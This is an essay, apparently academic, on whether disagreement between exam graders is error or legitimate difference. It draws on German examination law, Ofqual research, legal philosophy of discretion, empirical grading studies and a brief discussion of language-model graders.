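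Exam authorities tend not to distinguish uncertainty about what a question assesses from uncertainty about what a student understood. *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a British government publication, divides disagreement between examiners into four kinds: failures to follow procedure, lapses of attention, uncertainty about what to infer from a student's response, and uncertainty about what the question is meant to assess. It counts the first two as errors and accepts that the other two can leave more than one legitimate mark. But if examiners are unsure what the question assesses, there may be no best mark, whereas if they are unsure what the student understood, there is a fact that the script doesn't reveal. Another question or an oral exam could help them find out what the student understood, but not what the original question was meant to assess.

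### Answer latitude

German examination law puts the idea of a range into practice. Rozek (2023) explains in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* that, before 1991, the Federal Administrative Court let examiners decide even whether an answer was right or wrong, provided that they stayed within what scholars could seriously discuss. The court recognised no general principle that forbade examiners to mark a correct answer wrong. Judges intervened only when a misjudgement was so glaring that the result was plainly untenable.

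The Federal Constitutional Court ended this practice in two 1991 decisions on exams that people must pass to enter a profession. Such exams restrict the freedom of occupation, which the constitution protects. The state may keep out candidates who lack the necessary skills, but it may not damage a candidate's career merely because she and her examiner take different sides in a professional dispute. The court accepted that examiners need room for judgement when the answer to a question cannot be clearly determined, and held that candidates then need a corresponding "answer latitude". An examiner may not treat a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons.

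The Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2018), which represents Bavaria in the administrative courts, explains that the current state of the discipline determines whether a view is defensible, not the examiner's own opinion. If necessary, the court can ask expert witnesses whether a view meets that test. A minority view can meet it, but Rozek warns that a candidate can still argue for it badly, leave out steps or misapply it.

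Examiners therefore keep a good deal of freedom over the mark. According to a Munich administrative court (VG München, 2021), they still judge, among other things, the difficulty of the task, the quality of the presentation, the weight of strengths and weaknesses, and how many points to award where arithmetic doesn't fix the number. Nagl says that the student's latitude protects her result, not her mark. Suppose legal scholarship supports finding a contract in the lottery case, and the student argues for one consistently and with weighty reasons. An examiner breaks the rule by giving her a 3 for not finding a mere favour instead. But an examiner who accepts the contract and finds the argument thin can give her a 6, and a more impressed colleague can give her an 11.

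By allowing candidates a wider range of answers, this rule limits the verdicts that examiners may give. German courts treat whether a solution is defensible or wrong as a question with one right answer. An examiner must answer it correctly before she may choose among several marks for how good the solution is.

### Marks that are equally correct

Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, accepts a range more openly. Its *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019) describes an essay on the border between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge" that some examiners give 7 marks and others 8. Ofqual thinks it would be hard to call the 8 an error and the 7 the only legitimate mark. Exam boards call the mark chosen by senior examiners the "definitive mark", but Ofqual says other marks are often "equally correct".

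Even when a range of marks is defensible, a mark outside it is wrong. Exam boards must try to narrow the range with good mark schemes and training. When a student asks for a review, the board must correct a wrong mark, but it should not replace one legitimate mark with another. A student with a 7 therefore can't get an 8 merely because a second examiner would have given it.

The range can be wide enough to affect grades. Ofqual estimates that a mathematics candidate has on average a 96 percent chance of getting the grade the principal examiner would have given. In history, English language and English literature, the chance is only 55 to 60 percent. These figures don't show how much of the disagreement is legitimate. *Marking consistency metrics*, the report on these measurements, concedes that some responses may have more than one legitimate mark and that the system doesn't capture these.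 A candidate can be counted as missing the principal examiner's grade whether the examiner overlooked a page or made a reasonable choice.

Dennis Sherwood, a commentator on exam grading, objects that if several marks can be correct for one answer, correct marking can produce ambiguous grades. If 13, 14, 15 and 16 are all correct marks for an answer, a script's total might correctly be 64, 65, 66 or 67. With a grade boundary at 66, the candidate could correctly receive either of two grades. Ofqual accepts this, saying that when a mark is close to a boundary, the grade on the other side may be legitimate too. Its position is consistent, but a university that requires the higher grade will admit or reject the student depending on which of the correct marks she received.

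### Keeping individual ratings

People who build language systems have reached a similar view. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argues that much of the disagreement among annotators that developers discard when they choose a single correct label is plausible variation, which they should distinguish from mistakes. She thinks this variation matters at every stage, from data collection to training and evaluation.

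Suppose three of five people call a comment offensive. The majority label is "offensive", the same as if all five had agreed. Judged against that label, a confident prediction of "offensive" looks perfect and an uncertain one looks worse, although the uncertain one may be the better response.

Perspectivists propose keeping the individual ratings. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak version, which collects several ratings but may eventually merge them, from a strong one, which preserves them through training and evaluation. For the Thai answer with the missing citation, a perspectivist would keep all three examiners' marks rather than replace them with their mean. Anyone using the data could then see that the examiners disagreed.

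However, keeping a rating doesn't make it defensible. A rater who misread the instructions leaves the same kind of record as one who read them in an unusual but reasonable way. A small panel may also miss a defensible verdict. Individual ratings are better evidence about the range than a majority vote, but someone still has to decide which of them belong in it.

### Who draws the edges

Someone who accepts any mark from 8 to 14 has to explain why a 7 is unacceptable. If there is a fact about where the range ends, then there is one correct answer to whether a 7 is defensible, and an examiner may be no more able to find that answer than to find the best mark. If there is no such fact, it is hard to see what would justify calling even a 3 a mistake.

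One reply, suggested by Hart's example of railway rates, is that some verdicts can be clearly inside or outside a range even when its boundary is unclear. A commission can know that a rate of almost nothing is unfair without knowing the lowest fair rate. Similarly, a 3 can be clearly too low even if nobody can say whether a 7 is.

This answers the philosophical worry, but an office that has to rule on the 7 must still decide what counts as defensible. In Germany, courts and their experts decide whether the candidate's solution is defensible, while in England exam boards decide whether the mark is. In both countries, they may simply rely on what most experts already accept. The range would then include only disagreements the profession has already noticed, and a candidate with a sound but unfamiliar argument would lose.

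The difficulty is worse when the range crosses a pass mark. If marks from 3 to 6 are defensible and 4 is a pass, the range view permits both passing and failing the candidate, so the office needs another rule to choose between them. It could pass anyone with a defensible passing mark. That would spare some competent candidates from failing, but it would also pass more people who aren't ready to practise, putting their future clients at risk. Ofqual discusses reporting a score with a margin, such as 173 plus or minus 4, instead of a grade, but expects that universities and other users would probably set their own cut-offs anyway.

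### Like work, unlike marks

Suppose two students hand in equally good scripts, and different examiners give them 8 and 14. On the range view, neither examiner has made a mistake if both marks are defensible. But the student with the 8 may lose a job to the other, and it won't help her that both marks were defensible.

The best reply is that two marks can each be defensible even when awarding both is not. Hart expected officials to choose as suits their office, and an examiner's office includes treating candidates alike. On this view, the student can complain of unequal treatment without showing that 14 was the right mark.

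German law gives her only part of this protection. Nagl explains that examiners must apply their own standards equally to every script they mark for a task, but needn't share those standards with other examiners. Equality is also the main reason courts leave examiners a margin of judgment. According to Rozek, examiners judge each script against their experience of comparable ones, and a court that set its own mark would take the candidate who sued out of that comparison. This makes sense for scripts marked by the same examiner, but it does much less for two students who had different examiners and may well compete for the same job.

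A defender of the range view can support Ofqual's duty to narrow the range without believing in a true mark. But Ofqual doubts that an exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, which would improve agreement, could test whether students can construct an argument. Some difference between examiners may be unavoidable when exams include essays, although that doesn't justify differences that a clearer mark scheme would remove.

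### Careless marks inside the range

Two examiners give the lottery student an 11. One reads the script twice and weighs her argument against the obvious objection, while the other skims the first page and guesses. The mark is defensible in both cases because a competent examiner could reach it with good reasons. Someone who asks only whether the mark lies within the range would therefore find no fault with the second examiner.

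Defenders can point out that accepting a range excuses only some kinds of disagreement. On the British classification, skipping a page is an attentional error even if the resulting mark happens to be legitimate. Hart would also deny that the second examiner exercised discretion, since he thinks the rationality of a discretionary decision depends mainly on how it is made. She could not honestly justify the 11 by describing how she reached it.

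Even when a mark is defensible, someone still has to find out how the examiner reached it. German examiners must give their essential reasons, which exposes an examiner who has none. But a fluent examiner can guess first and write the reasons afterwards, and a wide range makes this easier because she can plausibly defend an 8 or a 14. The same problem arises with a model grader that returns a polished justification with every score. If the student is entitled to an honest reading as well as a defensible mark, then giving a mark within the range doesn't fulfil the examiner's whole duty.

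## The case for a duty to seek the best verdict without a duty to reach it

The examiner who skims the lottery script and guesses 11 may have given the best mark by luck. If so, someone who holds the single-verdict view can't object to the number either.

On the third view, the examiner still went wrong, because she breached a duty to seek the best mark. An examiner fulfils that duty if she searches with due care, even if she misses the best mark, and breaches it otherwise, whatever mark she gives. If the duty were to reach the best mark, she would breach it by giving any other mark, however carefully she worked.

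### Four examiners

Suppose the best mark for the script is 11, that 9 is also defensible, and that four examiners mark it.

| What the examiner does | Duty to reach the best mark | Duty to give a defensible mark | Duty to seek the best mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, gives 11 | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| Reads carefully, gives 9 | breached | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| Skims, gives 11 | fulfilled | fulfilled | breached |
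| Skims, gives 9 | breached | fulfilled | breached |

The second examiner reads everything and weighs it, but slightly underrates the student's answer to the main objection. She has failed in a duty to reach the best mark, though with a good excuse, but not in a duty to seek it. Nobody would punish her either way, but the difference matters if she asks what she should have done differently. She can act on a duty to seek the best mark, but a duty to reach it implies only that she should have given an 11. That is true but useless to her, because she had done everything a careful examiner does and still couldn't see that 11 was best.

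The third examiner is the harder case for anyone who cares only about the mark. She would have given the same 11 if the student had filled the second page with nonsense, so her mark hardly depends on the work. This student was lucky, but the examiner may misjudge the next student's work.

Being careful takes more than sincerity. An examiner who doesn't know contract law could read the script five times in good faith and still not know whether the argument works. The duty to seek the best verdict therefore has to include competence, and an examiner who lacks it should decline to mark the script.

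### Doctors and carriers

French law, and other civil-law systems influenced by it, similarly distinguish obligations of result from obligations of means. A carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result. If the parcel doesn't arrive, the customer needn't prove that the driver was careless, and the carrier usually escapes liability only by proving that an unforeseeable and unpreventable outside event stopped the delivery. A doctor normally owes means. She must treat the patient as a competent doctor would, and a patient who doesn't recover has to prove that the treatment fell short of that standard to hold her liable.

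Lawyers often explain the difference by how much control the person has over the outcome. By this test, judging how persuasive an argument is looks more like medicine, because even a good examiner can't be sure of getting it right. But adding up the points and entering them under the right candidate's number is more like carrying parcels. She has to get these tasks right, and an exam office would correct a wrong total however carefully she had added.

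The comparison with doctors is also weaker because doctors can find out which treatments work by seeing whether patients recover. Examiners get no such feedback, so they can't check in the same way which marking habits lead to the best marks. They know that someone who reads the second page will find merits that a skimmer misses, but they have much less evidence about, say, how long to think about a borderline script.

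An obligation of means also leaves the patient to bear the harm when a careful doctor makes a mistake. If examiners owe only a careful search for the best verdict, the student given a 9 by a careful examiner seems to be in the same position.

### What the student is entitled to

For Dworkin, legal concepts such as a valid contract link one person's right to an official's duty. If the contract is valid, the plaintiff has a right to win and the judge has a duty to decide for him. Conter (1980), who goes on to reject Dworkin's theory, explains in *The Legal Philosophy of Ronald Dworkin* that, on this view, neither side could have a right to win if the judge could permissibly decide for either. By the same reasoning, if the student has a right to an 11, an examiner who gives her a 9 must have breached a duty, and a duty merely to seek the best mark would not be enough.

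This reasoning depends on the assumption, which Levenbook (1981) makes explicit in *Discretion and Dispositive Concepts*, that a judge's duty to reach a decision is always owed to the party whom the decision favours. Without that assumption, a party's entitlement to a decision doesn't settle whether the judge is obliged to make it. Levenbook also considers cases in which the law fully settles the parties' rights, but the duty that follows from those rights conflicts with a duty from another source. She cites the American rule that appeal courts generally treat an error as waived if nobody argues it. Suppose a trial judge misreads a statute and the loser's lawyer forgets to raise the point on appeal. The loser was entitled to win under the statute, yet the appeal judges may be obliged to leave the decision alone.

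In exams, too, the mark an examiner ought to give can differ from the mark the student is entitled to. If she reads a script carefully and honestly concludes that it deserves a 9, she ought to give it a 9, even if the student is entitled to an 11. If she gave it an 11 because she liked the handwriting, the student would get the right mark, but she would have broken her duty.

So the student can be entitled to the best mark, if there is one, while the examiner owes her only a careful search for it. The exam office can take on the remaining duty to correct a mark once someone shows that it is wrong, so the student doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Defenders of the single-verdict view may feel that this gives them most of what they wanted, and it does grant the student's claim to the best mark. They still disagree with the third view about whether a careful examiner who misses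 that mark has failed.

### What to aim at and what to leave alone

An exam office has to decide what its examiners should aim at and which marks its reviewers should leave alone. It can tell examiners to look for the one best mark and still tell reviewers to let any defensible mark stand.

In *The Application and Impact of Judicial Discretion in Commercial Litigation*, Sharpe gives an example from baseball. Nobody can review an umpire's call of a third strike, but the umpire must still try to get it right. Sharpe, writing as a trial judge in Ontario, thinks the same is true of judges. If parties could appeal every ruling during a trial, the courts would stop functioning, and a rich party could wear down a poor one with appeals. A trial judge is also better placed than an appeal judge to decide whether a witness is lying. These are good reasons for others to leave her decision alone, but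 not for her to care less about which witness is telling the truth.

*An Essay on Discretion* (Christie, 1986) discusses a similar distinction by the legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg. Rosenberg's primary discretion closely resembles Dworkin's strong discretion. A judge has secondary discretion when a higher court will let her decision stand even if it is mistaken, which Rosenberg calls "a right to be wrong without incurring reversal". One of his examples is a 1961 college football game between Syracuse and Notre Dame. Notre Dame missed a kick as time ran out, and a Syracuse player then committed a foul. The officials gave Notre Dame another kick, which the rules didn't allow, and Notre Dame scored and won 17–15. The result stood even though everyone agreed that the officials were wrong.

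Christie argues that the right to be wrong differs in practice from the right to do as you like, because people can criticise the two kinds of decision differently. Either kind can be stupid or impractical, but only a decision made under secondary discretion can also be wrong. He recognises that this assumes there is a way to determine the correct answer. There was one for the extra kick, though there may not be one for an essay. Even then, the student can criticise her examiner for not having looked for the correct answer.

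In England, a reviewer must not replace one legitimate mark with another. An examiner who took this rule for reviewers as advice on marking might conclude that she can stop at the first mark she could defend. Suppose any mark from 8 to 14 is defensible. A neat script gives her an initial impression of 13, which she finds she could defend, so she stops there. If the same answer were in messy handwriting, her first impression might be 9, and she would stop there because she could defend that too. A reviewer would uphold either mark, so nobody would notice that handwriting had made a difference of four points.

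An examiner who has to seek the best mark may start from the same impressions, but she also has to ask whether the script supports a different mark better. The argument is the same in both copies, so she should give both much the same mark. She has two hundred scripts to read, so she too must stop somewhere, but she stops when more reading is unlikely to change her mind, which may be well after she has found a mark she could defend.

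### Where the duty comes from

Sharpe wrote about commercial law, where Canadian courts had come to prefer broad principles to strict rules. For example, a claim for unjust enrichment requires that one person gained, another correspondingly lost, and no legal reason, such as a contract, entitles the first to keep the gain. Nobody can apply that test mechanically, but Sharpe thinks the judge still weighs the facts and the principles as she would under a stricter rule, and must look for the result that fits them best. She can't treat several results as acceptable and tell the loser that she simply chose one.

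He bases this on the parties' legitimate expectations, the judge's oath and the expectation that she will give reasons. But he describes her duty in two ways. In one place it is an "obligation to be right", which is a duty to achieve a result, like a carrier's duty to deliver. A few lines later she must do her best to get it right, which is a duty of effort, like a doctor's. The rest of his argument fits the duty of effort better. He accepts that judges have bad days and prejudices, and says that their failures shouldn't obscure what they aspire to. He also takes no side in the philosophical dispute over how far the law determines an answer, and describes his view as the working hypothesis of the legal system. A judge can be guided by the hypothesis that there is a best result even if it sometimes turns out to be false.

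The parties' expectations don't settle which duty a judge or grader has, because litigants would surely like a guarantee of the right result, and students a guarantee of the right mark. Donohue (1987) offers a more promising basis in *Judicial Right Answers In The Common Law*, arguing that it is useful for institutions to give some people a duty to judge what the right answer is and others a duty to choose, and that the purpose of the task determines which duty fits. He derives the common-law judge's duty to search for right answers from her role, and rejects attempts to derive it from the concept of law.

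An exam office can let a clerk choose among several equally good dates for an exam, but it can't let examiners choose marks that way. Universities and employers use marks to learn about candidates, and from freely chosen marks they would learn more about the examiners. On this account, the duty to seek the best verdict holds only where marks serve that purpose. A teacher who marks a practice quiz to encourage her class may have a different duty.

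People who think judges sometimes have a free choice can also accept a duty to seek the best verdict. According to Conter, Hart relied on arguments by Kent Greenawalt, among others, against the claim that every case has one right answer. Greenawalt asked in a 1975 article whether judges are always legally bound to reach one particular conclusion. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, quotes his definition of discretion, which covers cases in which the law leaves a judge free to decide either way after she "has consulted all relevant legal materials". She has this freedom only after that search, so a judge who stops at the first arguable result doesn't yet know whether she has any discretion.

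Waluchow (2021), in *The Misconceived Quest for the Elusive Right Answer*, argues that constitutional courts can decide legitimately without unique right answers. It is hard to tell whether a particular case has one, and judges who exercise discretion aren't simply choosing as they please. He thinks judges should commit to a process and follow the moral commitments embedded in their community's constitution rather than their own ideal morality. By analogy, an examiner should mark by the standards of the exam rather than her private idea of a good lawyer. But Waluchow's argument supports requiring care more clearly than it supports requiring a search for the best answer, because a process can be honest and careful without being such a search. A committee, for example, can follow a fair procedure and then vote for what it likes.

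### Looking for something that may not exist

A grader can have a duty to look for a best mark even though there may be none. Doctors often have to look for things that may not be there, and a doctor who examines a scan for a tumour has done her duty even if she finds none.

A duty to reach the best mark is harder to defend than a duty to seek it, because an examiner can always comply with a duty to seek but can't give a mark that doesn't exist. Conter makes this point about the law. He thinks that if the thesis that every case has one right answer implies a set of duties, judges will sometimes be unable to comply with all of them.

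The objection is more serious if hard cases never have a best answer. Donohue argues that legal positivists, who hold roughly that law is what people have laid down or accepted as law, must say that a judge's search for the right answer is bound to fail. He counts this against positivism, but a positivist could reply that it counts against the duty to search instead, since people shouldn't have to spend their lives on a hopeless search.

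The search is worthwhile whichever side wins that argument, because an examiner who fails to find a single best mark can still rule out worse ones. The jury with the three prize essays, for example, finds no winner, but by looking for one it learns that it may not choose C. The duty can also be stated as a duty to ask, before settling on a mark, whether anything in the script or the standard favours a different one, and to take the answer seriously. An examiner who doubts that best marks exist can do that sincerely.

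### Can anyone tell whether she looked?

The duty to seek the best verdict mostly concerns what an examiner does, such as reading every page and considering the obvious alternative. Other people can therefore sometimes tell whether she fulfilled it, which they couldn't if it were a duty to have a certain attitude. Similarly, patients can sometimes show from the records that a doctor skipped a test, without knowing how the doctor felt about it.

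Written reasons help, but Sharpe seems too confident in claiming that having to give them "swiftly and surely exposes an uninformed hunch". Miller, in *Judicial Preference*, describes judges who pick the result they prefer and then present it in the language of impartiality and general principle, like a fluent examiner who guesses first and justifies the guess afterwards.

A hunch needn't be a sign of carelessness, though. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson, whom Sharpe quotes, admitted in 1929 that he waited for a flash of intuition before deciding a case, but only after he had gone through all the available material and thought it over. An examiner who reads the whole script, thinks about it and then finds that a mark of 11 feels right may have searched properly for the best mark.

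Some breaches will go unnoticed, especially the third examiner's, because nobody complains about the best mark. That makes the duty harder to enforce but does not remove it. *Understanding Judicial Discretion* (1982) separates the question of whether judges exercise discretion from the question of whether they are entitled to it, and whether examiners skim is likewise separate from whether they are entitled to. A duty to reach the best verdict is even harder to enforce, because the student has to show that some other mark was best. She can prove a careless search by showing that her examiner never read page two.

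### Ties

Suppose an examiner has searched for the best mark with due care and has equally good reasons for a 10 and an 11. She has met her duty to seek the best verdict, but she still has to give a mark.

Miller thinks judges are sometimes in this position and may then decide by personal preference. Someone with a moral dilemma can sometimes decline to resolve it, but a judge has to decide the case. In the 1963 Florida case *Morrison v. Thoelke*, the court regretted having to choose when both sides had persuasive arguments. Many legal theorists think that a judge who runs out of legal reasons should look for a decisive reason outside the law, such as a moral one. Miller answers that those reasons can conflict too, and that when no reason is decisive, the judge has a right, as well as the power, to pick.

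It is easy to declare a tie too early. Another of Miller's examples is *Argersinger v. Hamlin*, in which the US Supreme Court extended poor defendants' right to a lawyer to some petty offences, although it had read the same constitutional amendment as giving no right to a jury for similar offences. He thinks no reason decisively favoured either ruling. A defender of further search could reply that going without a lawyer usually harms a defendant more than going without a jury, which might have been a reason to treat the two rights differently.

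If the tie is real, drawing lots keeps an examiner from repeatedly favouring the same sort of candidate without noticing, as she might if she chose by preference. Farago (1980), in *Judicial Cybernetics*, accepts that some cases have no right answer but prefers the abilities of judges to the mechanical use of an arbitrary rule. That makes sense while a judge might still find a reason to decide one way, but her abilities don't help once there are no more reasons to find. The better argument against lots is that an examiner who can use them may be tempted to call any difficult script a tie and stop searching early.

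For marks, a fixed rule is better than either. Suppose forty equally good scripts all end in a tie between 10 and 11. If the examiner tosses a coin for each, about twenty students will get a 10 and the rest an 11. If the office told her beforehand to give the higher mark, all forty get an 11. A prize that only one essay can win is different, because a rule in favour of the candidate can't choose between two candidates. If the jury has searched properly and neither essay is better, drawing lots seems fair.

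An examiner who has searched with due care can apply the same rule whether she has found a real tie or merely can't see which mark is better. This is a considerable practical advantage of the third view, since examiners often won't know which situation they are in.

### Whether a model can seek

The reasons a model grader gives for its score may not be a record of a search for the best verdict. A language model writes its output in sequence, so reasons written after the score could not have affected it. Reasons written before the score may have affected it, but the score may also depend on something they leave out, such as the length of the answer.

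Human examiners have the same problem, but in one way it is easier to investigate in a model. Someone can remove the student's reply to the main objection, give the model the script again, and see whether the score changes, whereas a human examiner would remember the first reading.

This suggests a modest sense in which a model can seek the best verdict. Its score has to change with the features that the standard makes relevant, and the process that produces the score has to give rival verdicts a real chance. None of this requires the model to want anything. By this measure, asking a model for a score once involves little searching. Asking ten times and getting a 6 each time shows that the score is stable, but the model may not have considered anything new after the first run.

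Developers can also train a model to predict the mean of several examiners' marks, which is a different task from looking for the best mark. The model may become very good at this, but its ideal score for the Thai answer with the missing citation is then a compromise that no examiner chose, even if the regulation, properly read, fully supports one examiner's mark.

Even a model that seeks well in this sense doesn't owe the student anything, at least as duties are usually understood. The exam office does, and it can't meet that duty by pointing to the model's reasons. The office is like a doctor who relies on a scanner. She has to choose a suitable machine, check whether it works for this kind of patient, and look again when the image doesn't fit the symptoms. If the office knows only that the model's scores usually fall within the range examiners give, it has some evidence that the scores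 are defensible, but it still has to find out whether they depend on what the students wrote.

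## Is disagreement between graders error or legitimate difference?

When two examiners give the same script marks of 3 and 11, an exam office can try to train them to agree or accept both marks as defensible. The better response depends on why the marks differ, and the three positions lead to different expectations about why.

If disagreement is error, examiners' marks should converge as they get more training and take more care, and the average of many marks should be close to the mark the script deserves. If disagreement is legitimate, careful examiners should keep differing in stable ways that they can explain. An examiner who gives a script a 3 because she thinks the conclusion matters most should give a similar script a 3 next week for the same reason. People who hold the third view can accept either answer for a particular script, but they need a fair amount of disagreement to come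 from poor searching. Otherwise, a duty to search carefully would change few marks.

Neither prediction settles whether disagreement is error or legitimate difference. Training can make examiners agree by imposing a convention on them, whether or not the convention is right. An examiner who dislikes untidy handwriting may mark it down consistently over time, so stability distinguishes a considered view from noise but not from bias.

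### What averaging achieves

In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), Klein and Hart studied the American law professors whose mean grade was much more reliable than any single professor's. The professors graded answers to a contracts question that 16 law schools had included in their final exams. A professor at each school sent in five answers, and each professor then graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale. Differences between the answers accounted for 58 percent of the variance in grades, and differences between professors, together with noise, accounted for the other 42 percent.

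If the professors' departures from the common view are independent, averaging the grades of 17 professors leaves the first part at .58 and divides the second, .42, by 17, which gives about .025. The reliability of the average is then .58/(.58 + .025) = .96. The Spearman-Brown formula, the standard formula for the reliability of a mean, gives the same result. (Klein and Hart describe one professor from each of 16 schools while Nagl counts 17, but the formula gives .96 for both.) Averaging the grades of two professors would give a reliability of .73, and it takes seven professors to get past .90.

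A grade averaged over 17 graders therefore depends little on which graders a student happens to get. The average also seems to have measured something real, since it correlated .62 with students' overall first-year grades, much of which other teachers presumably set. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that high grades on such answers went with discussing major rather than minor issues and with arguing both sides.

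But the average grade also correlated .56 with the length of the answer and .25 with the quality of the handwriting. Longer answers may have earned higher grades because they contained more law. Neat handwriting doesn't improve an answer's legal content, although careful students may write both better answers and more neatly. If messy handwriting led every professor to grade slightly lower, averaging their grades would not reduce the effect.

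### Schools of marking

Averaging can also hide a disagreement about what good work is. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately did not try to make them agree. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 percent received at least seven of the nine. The median correlation between pairs of readers was .31.

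Diederich and colleagues used correlations between readers' grades to identify five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. Readers' professions seem to explain little of this grouping, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

If we treat .31 as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of all 53 readers a reliability of 53 × .31 / (1 + 52 × .31), or .96 again. The average from readers divided into five schools can therefore be as reliable as the average from the law professors, who agreed with each other much more.

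The lottery script shows how this happens. Suppose that half of all examiners mark mainly the conclusion and give it a 3, while half mark mainly the argument and give it an 11. A panel with ten of each gives an average of 7, and so does every other panel with the same mix, but no examiner thinks the script deserves a 7. If the office happens to recruit fifteen examiners from the first group and five from the second, the average drops to 5, although neither the script nor any examiner's opinion has changed.

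If graders' differences are legitimate, we would expect to find schools of thought among them, but members of a school can also share a mistake. Diederich and colleagues also attribute more than half of the variability in grades to random variation or the preferences of individual readers. The random part fits the error view better. An individual preference could be a prejudice or a sensible view that few others hold.

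### Strict markers and odd pairings

Hufeld's average gap of 6.47 points is between the highest and lowest of a script's 15 or 16 marks, so it compares a very lucky student with a very unlucky one. The standard deviation of the marks for a script averaged 1.85 points, which implies that two correctors picked at random would typically differ by only about two points if the marks follow a bell curve, as Hufeld assumes.

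Some of that difference arises because some correctors mark more harshly than others. Two of the correctors marked the same ten scripts, and one gave 8.4 points on average while the other gave 4.7. An exam office could remove most of this difference by adjusting their marks up or down, without deciding which of them was right.

No adjustment of that kind can reconcile two other graders, who disagree about which of two scripts is better. One gave the first script a 4 and the second an 11, while the other gave the first a 10 and the second a 7.

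In an analysis of variance on the marks Hufeld published, about 30 percent of the variance among marks for the same script came from correctors' general severity (between 24 and 35 percent in the three groups of correctors). The other 70 percent or so was specific to the combination of corrector and script. That part may include considered views about what makes a good answer in administrative law, but it also includes the effects of skipped pages and tiredness. Nobody can separate the two in these data, because each corrector marked each script only once.

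Hufeld suspects that the disagreement comes from uncertainty about what legal ability is and what a given grade requires. He warns against applying his results to the state exam, since he studied a single mock exam for beginners and some correctors at that level are new to the job. More experienced examiners may well agree more closely. Still, Schleswig-Holstein's exam rules provide for cases where two examiners differ by more than six points, so such gaps presumably occur there too.

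The intraclass correlation is a poor guide to how much graders disagree, because it also depends on how different the scripts are. Hufeld reports three coefficients, each from five scripts. Marks for the same script varied about as much in the set with the high coefficient, 0.86, as in the set with a coefficient of 0.62 (the average variances were 3.4 and 3.3). The first coefficient was higher because that set contained both very bad and very good scripts, with average marks from 3.00 to 14.07, while the averages in the second set ran from 3.75 to 8.88. Hufeld instead takes the 0.86 as a sign that correctors agreed better about some scripts than about others.

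### Differences between subjects

English exam boards check their examiners during live marking by slipping in answers that senior examiners have already marked. Ofqual used 16.4 million marking records, nearly all from these checks, to estimate how often candidates get the "definitive" grade. *Marking consistency metrics* puts the chance at 96 percent for one mathematics qualification but only 52 percent for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, at least 95 percent of candidates get the definitive grade or one next to it.

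Both sides can explain this ranking. Essays leave more room for legitimate judgement than short mathematics questions do, but they are also longer and harder to read, so examiners will make more mistakes with them. The percentages also depend on how wide the grades are. If a subject's grade boundaries are close together, a difference of two marks is more likely to change a candidate's grade, even if the examiners are as consistent as those in other subjects.

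The same report shows that agreement on six-mark questions in seven subjects was stable from 2013 to 2017. If training and monitoring could easily remove disagreement, we might expect agreement to have improved over those years. But this is weak evidence, because the figures don't compare examiners with more and less training.

The definitive mark can be wrong. The report concedes that this is possible when most examiners give an answer a different mark. An examiner who departs from the definitive mark may have caught a mistake by her seniors.

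### Fresh marks and second looks

Ofqual has also run an experiment to try to separate marking errors from differences of judgement. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, three in biology and four in English language. Each group received 100 scripts whose marking had been reviewed in 2016. Every examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed the other 50 with the original marks and comments visible, changing a mark only if it was an error. A difference looks legitimate if fresh marks for an answer vary but reviewers keep the original mark. If reviewers change it, the first examiner probably made a mistake.

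This inference proved unreliable because reviewers tended to keep the mark they were shown. Examiners who marked the same answers without seeing a mark could give consistently higher or lower marks than the reviewers did. So when reviewers left a mark unchanged, they may have judged it legitimate, or seeing it may have influenced them.

Morin and colleagues therefore picked 64 biology answers and 56 English answers with revealing patterns of marks, and discussed with the examiners why the marks might differ. They sorted the explanations into the four kinds of disagreement that Ofqual recognises, and many answers fell under more than one.

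| Source of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow procedure | 21 | 15 |
| Lapse of attention | 23 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about what the student meant or knew | 51 | 35 |
| Uncertainty about what the mark scheme rewards | 15 | 48 |

(In one passage they give the last English figure as 46.)

Many of the examiners' lapses in biology came from scanning for keywords. One student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", when it is the blood vessels that do, and some examiners saw the word and awarded the mark. They would presumably concede the mistake if someone pointed it out. The mark scheme is a more likely cause of the disagreement over a student who named two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones. Examiners gave 1 or 2 marks, because the scheme didn't specify whether wrong features cancel right ones. In English, a student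 claimed that £500 could provide a small city with clean water, and examiners weren't sure whether a test of writing should penalise an absurd claim.

Ofqual counts only the first two rows of the table as errors, but the third row includes some very bad reasons for a mark, so the table doesn't establish that most disagreement in English is legitimate. Morin and colleagues included in that row examiners who took scruffy writing as a sign that the candidate was a boy who couldn't be bothered, and one who said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." They note that some of the resulting marks might count as errors. The row also covers subtle answers whose merits some examiners missed on a first reading. English examiners said that time pressure usually allowed them only one reading, so some of these differences are probably the kind of disagreement the third view needs, which a longer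 search would have removed.

The first row may include some legitimate marks, because a mark could count as a failure to follow procedure if the principal examiner and others declared it outside the acceptable range. In the English meetings, senior examiners deferred to the principal examiner and were often reluctant to admit that they had given a very different mark, so a defensible minority reading could easily have been counted as an error. The examiners also didn't always remember their own marks, so some of their explanations were guesses.

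### When committees disagree

In the two NeurIPS experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which shows that disagreement can be large even when whole committees make the decisions. Suppose each committee accepts 40 of 160 papers and 20 papers are on both lists. The committees then agree on 120 papers, or 75 percent. But two committees that each picked 40 papers at random would agree on about 100, so kappa is only about 0.33.

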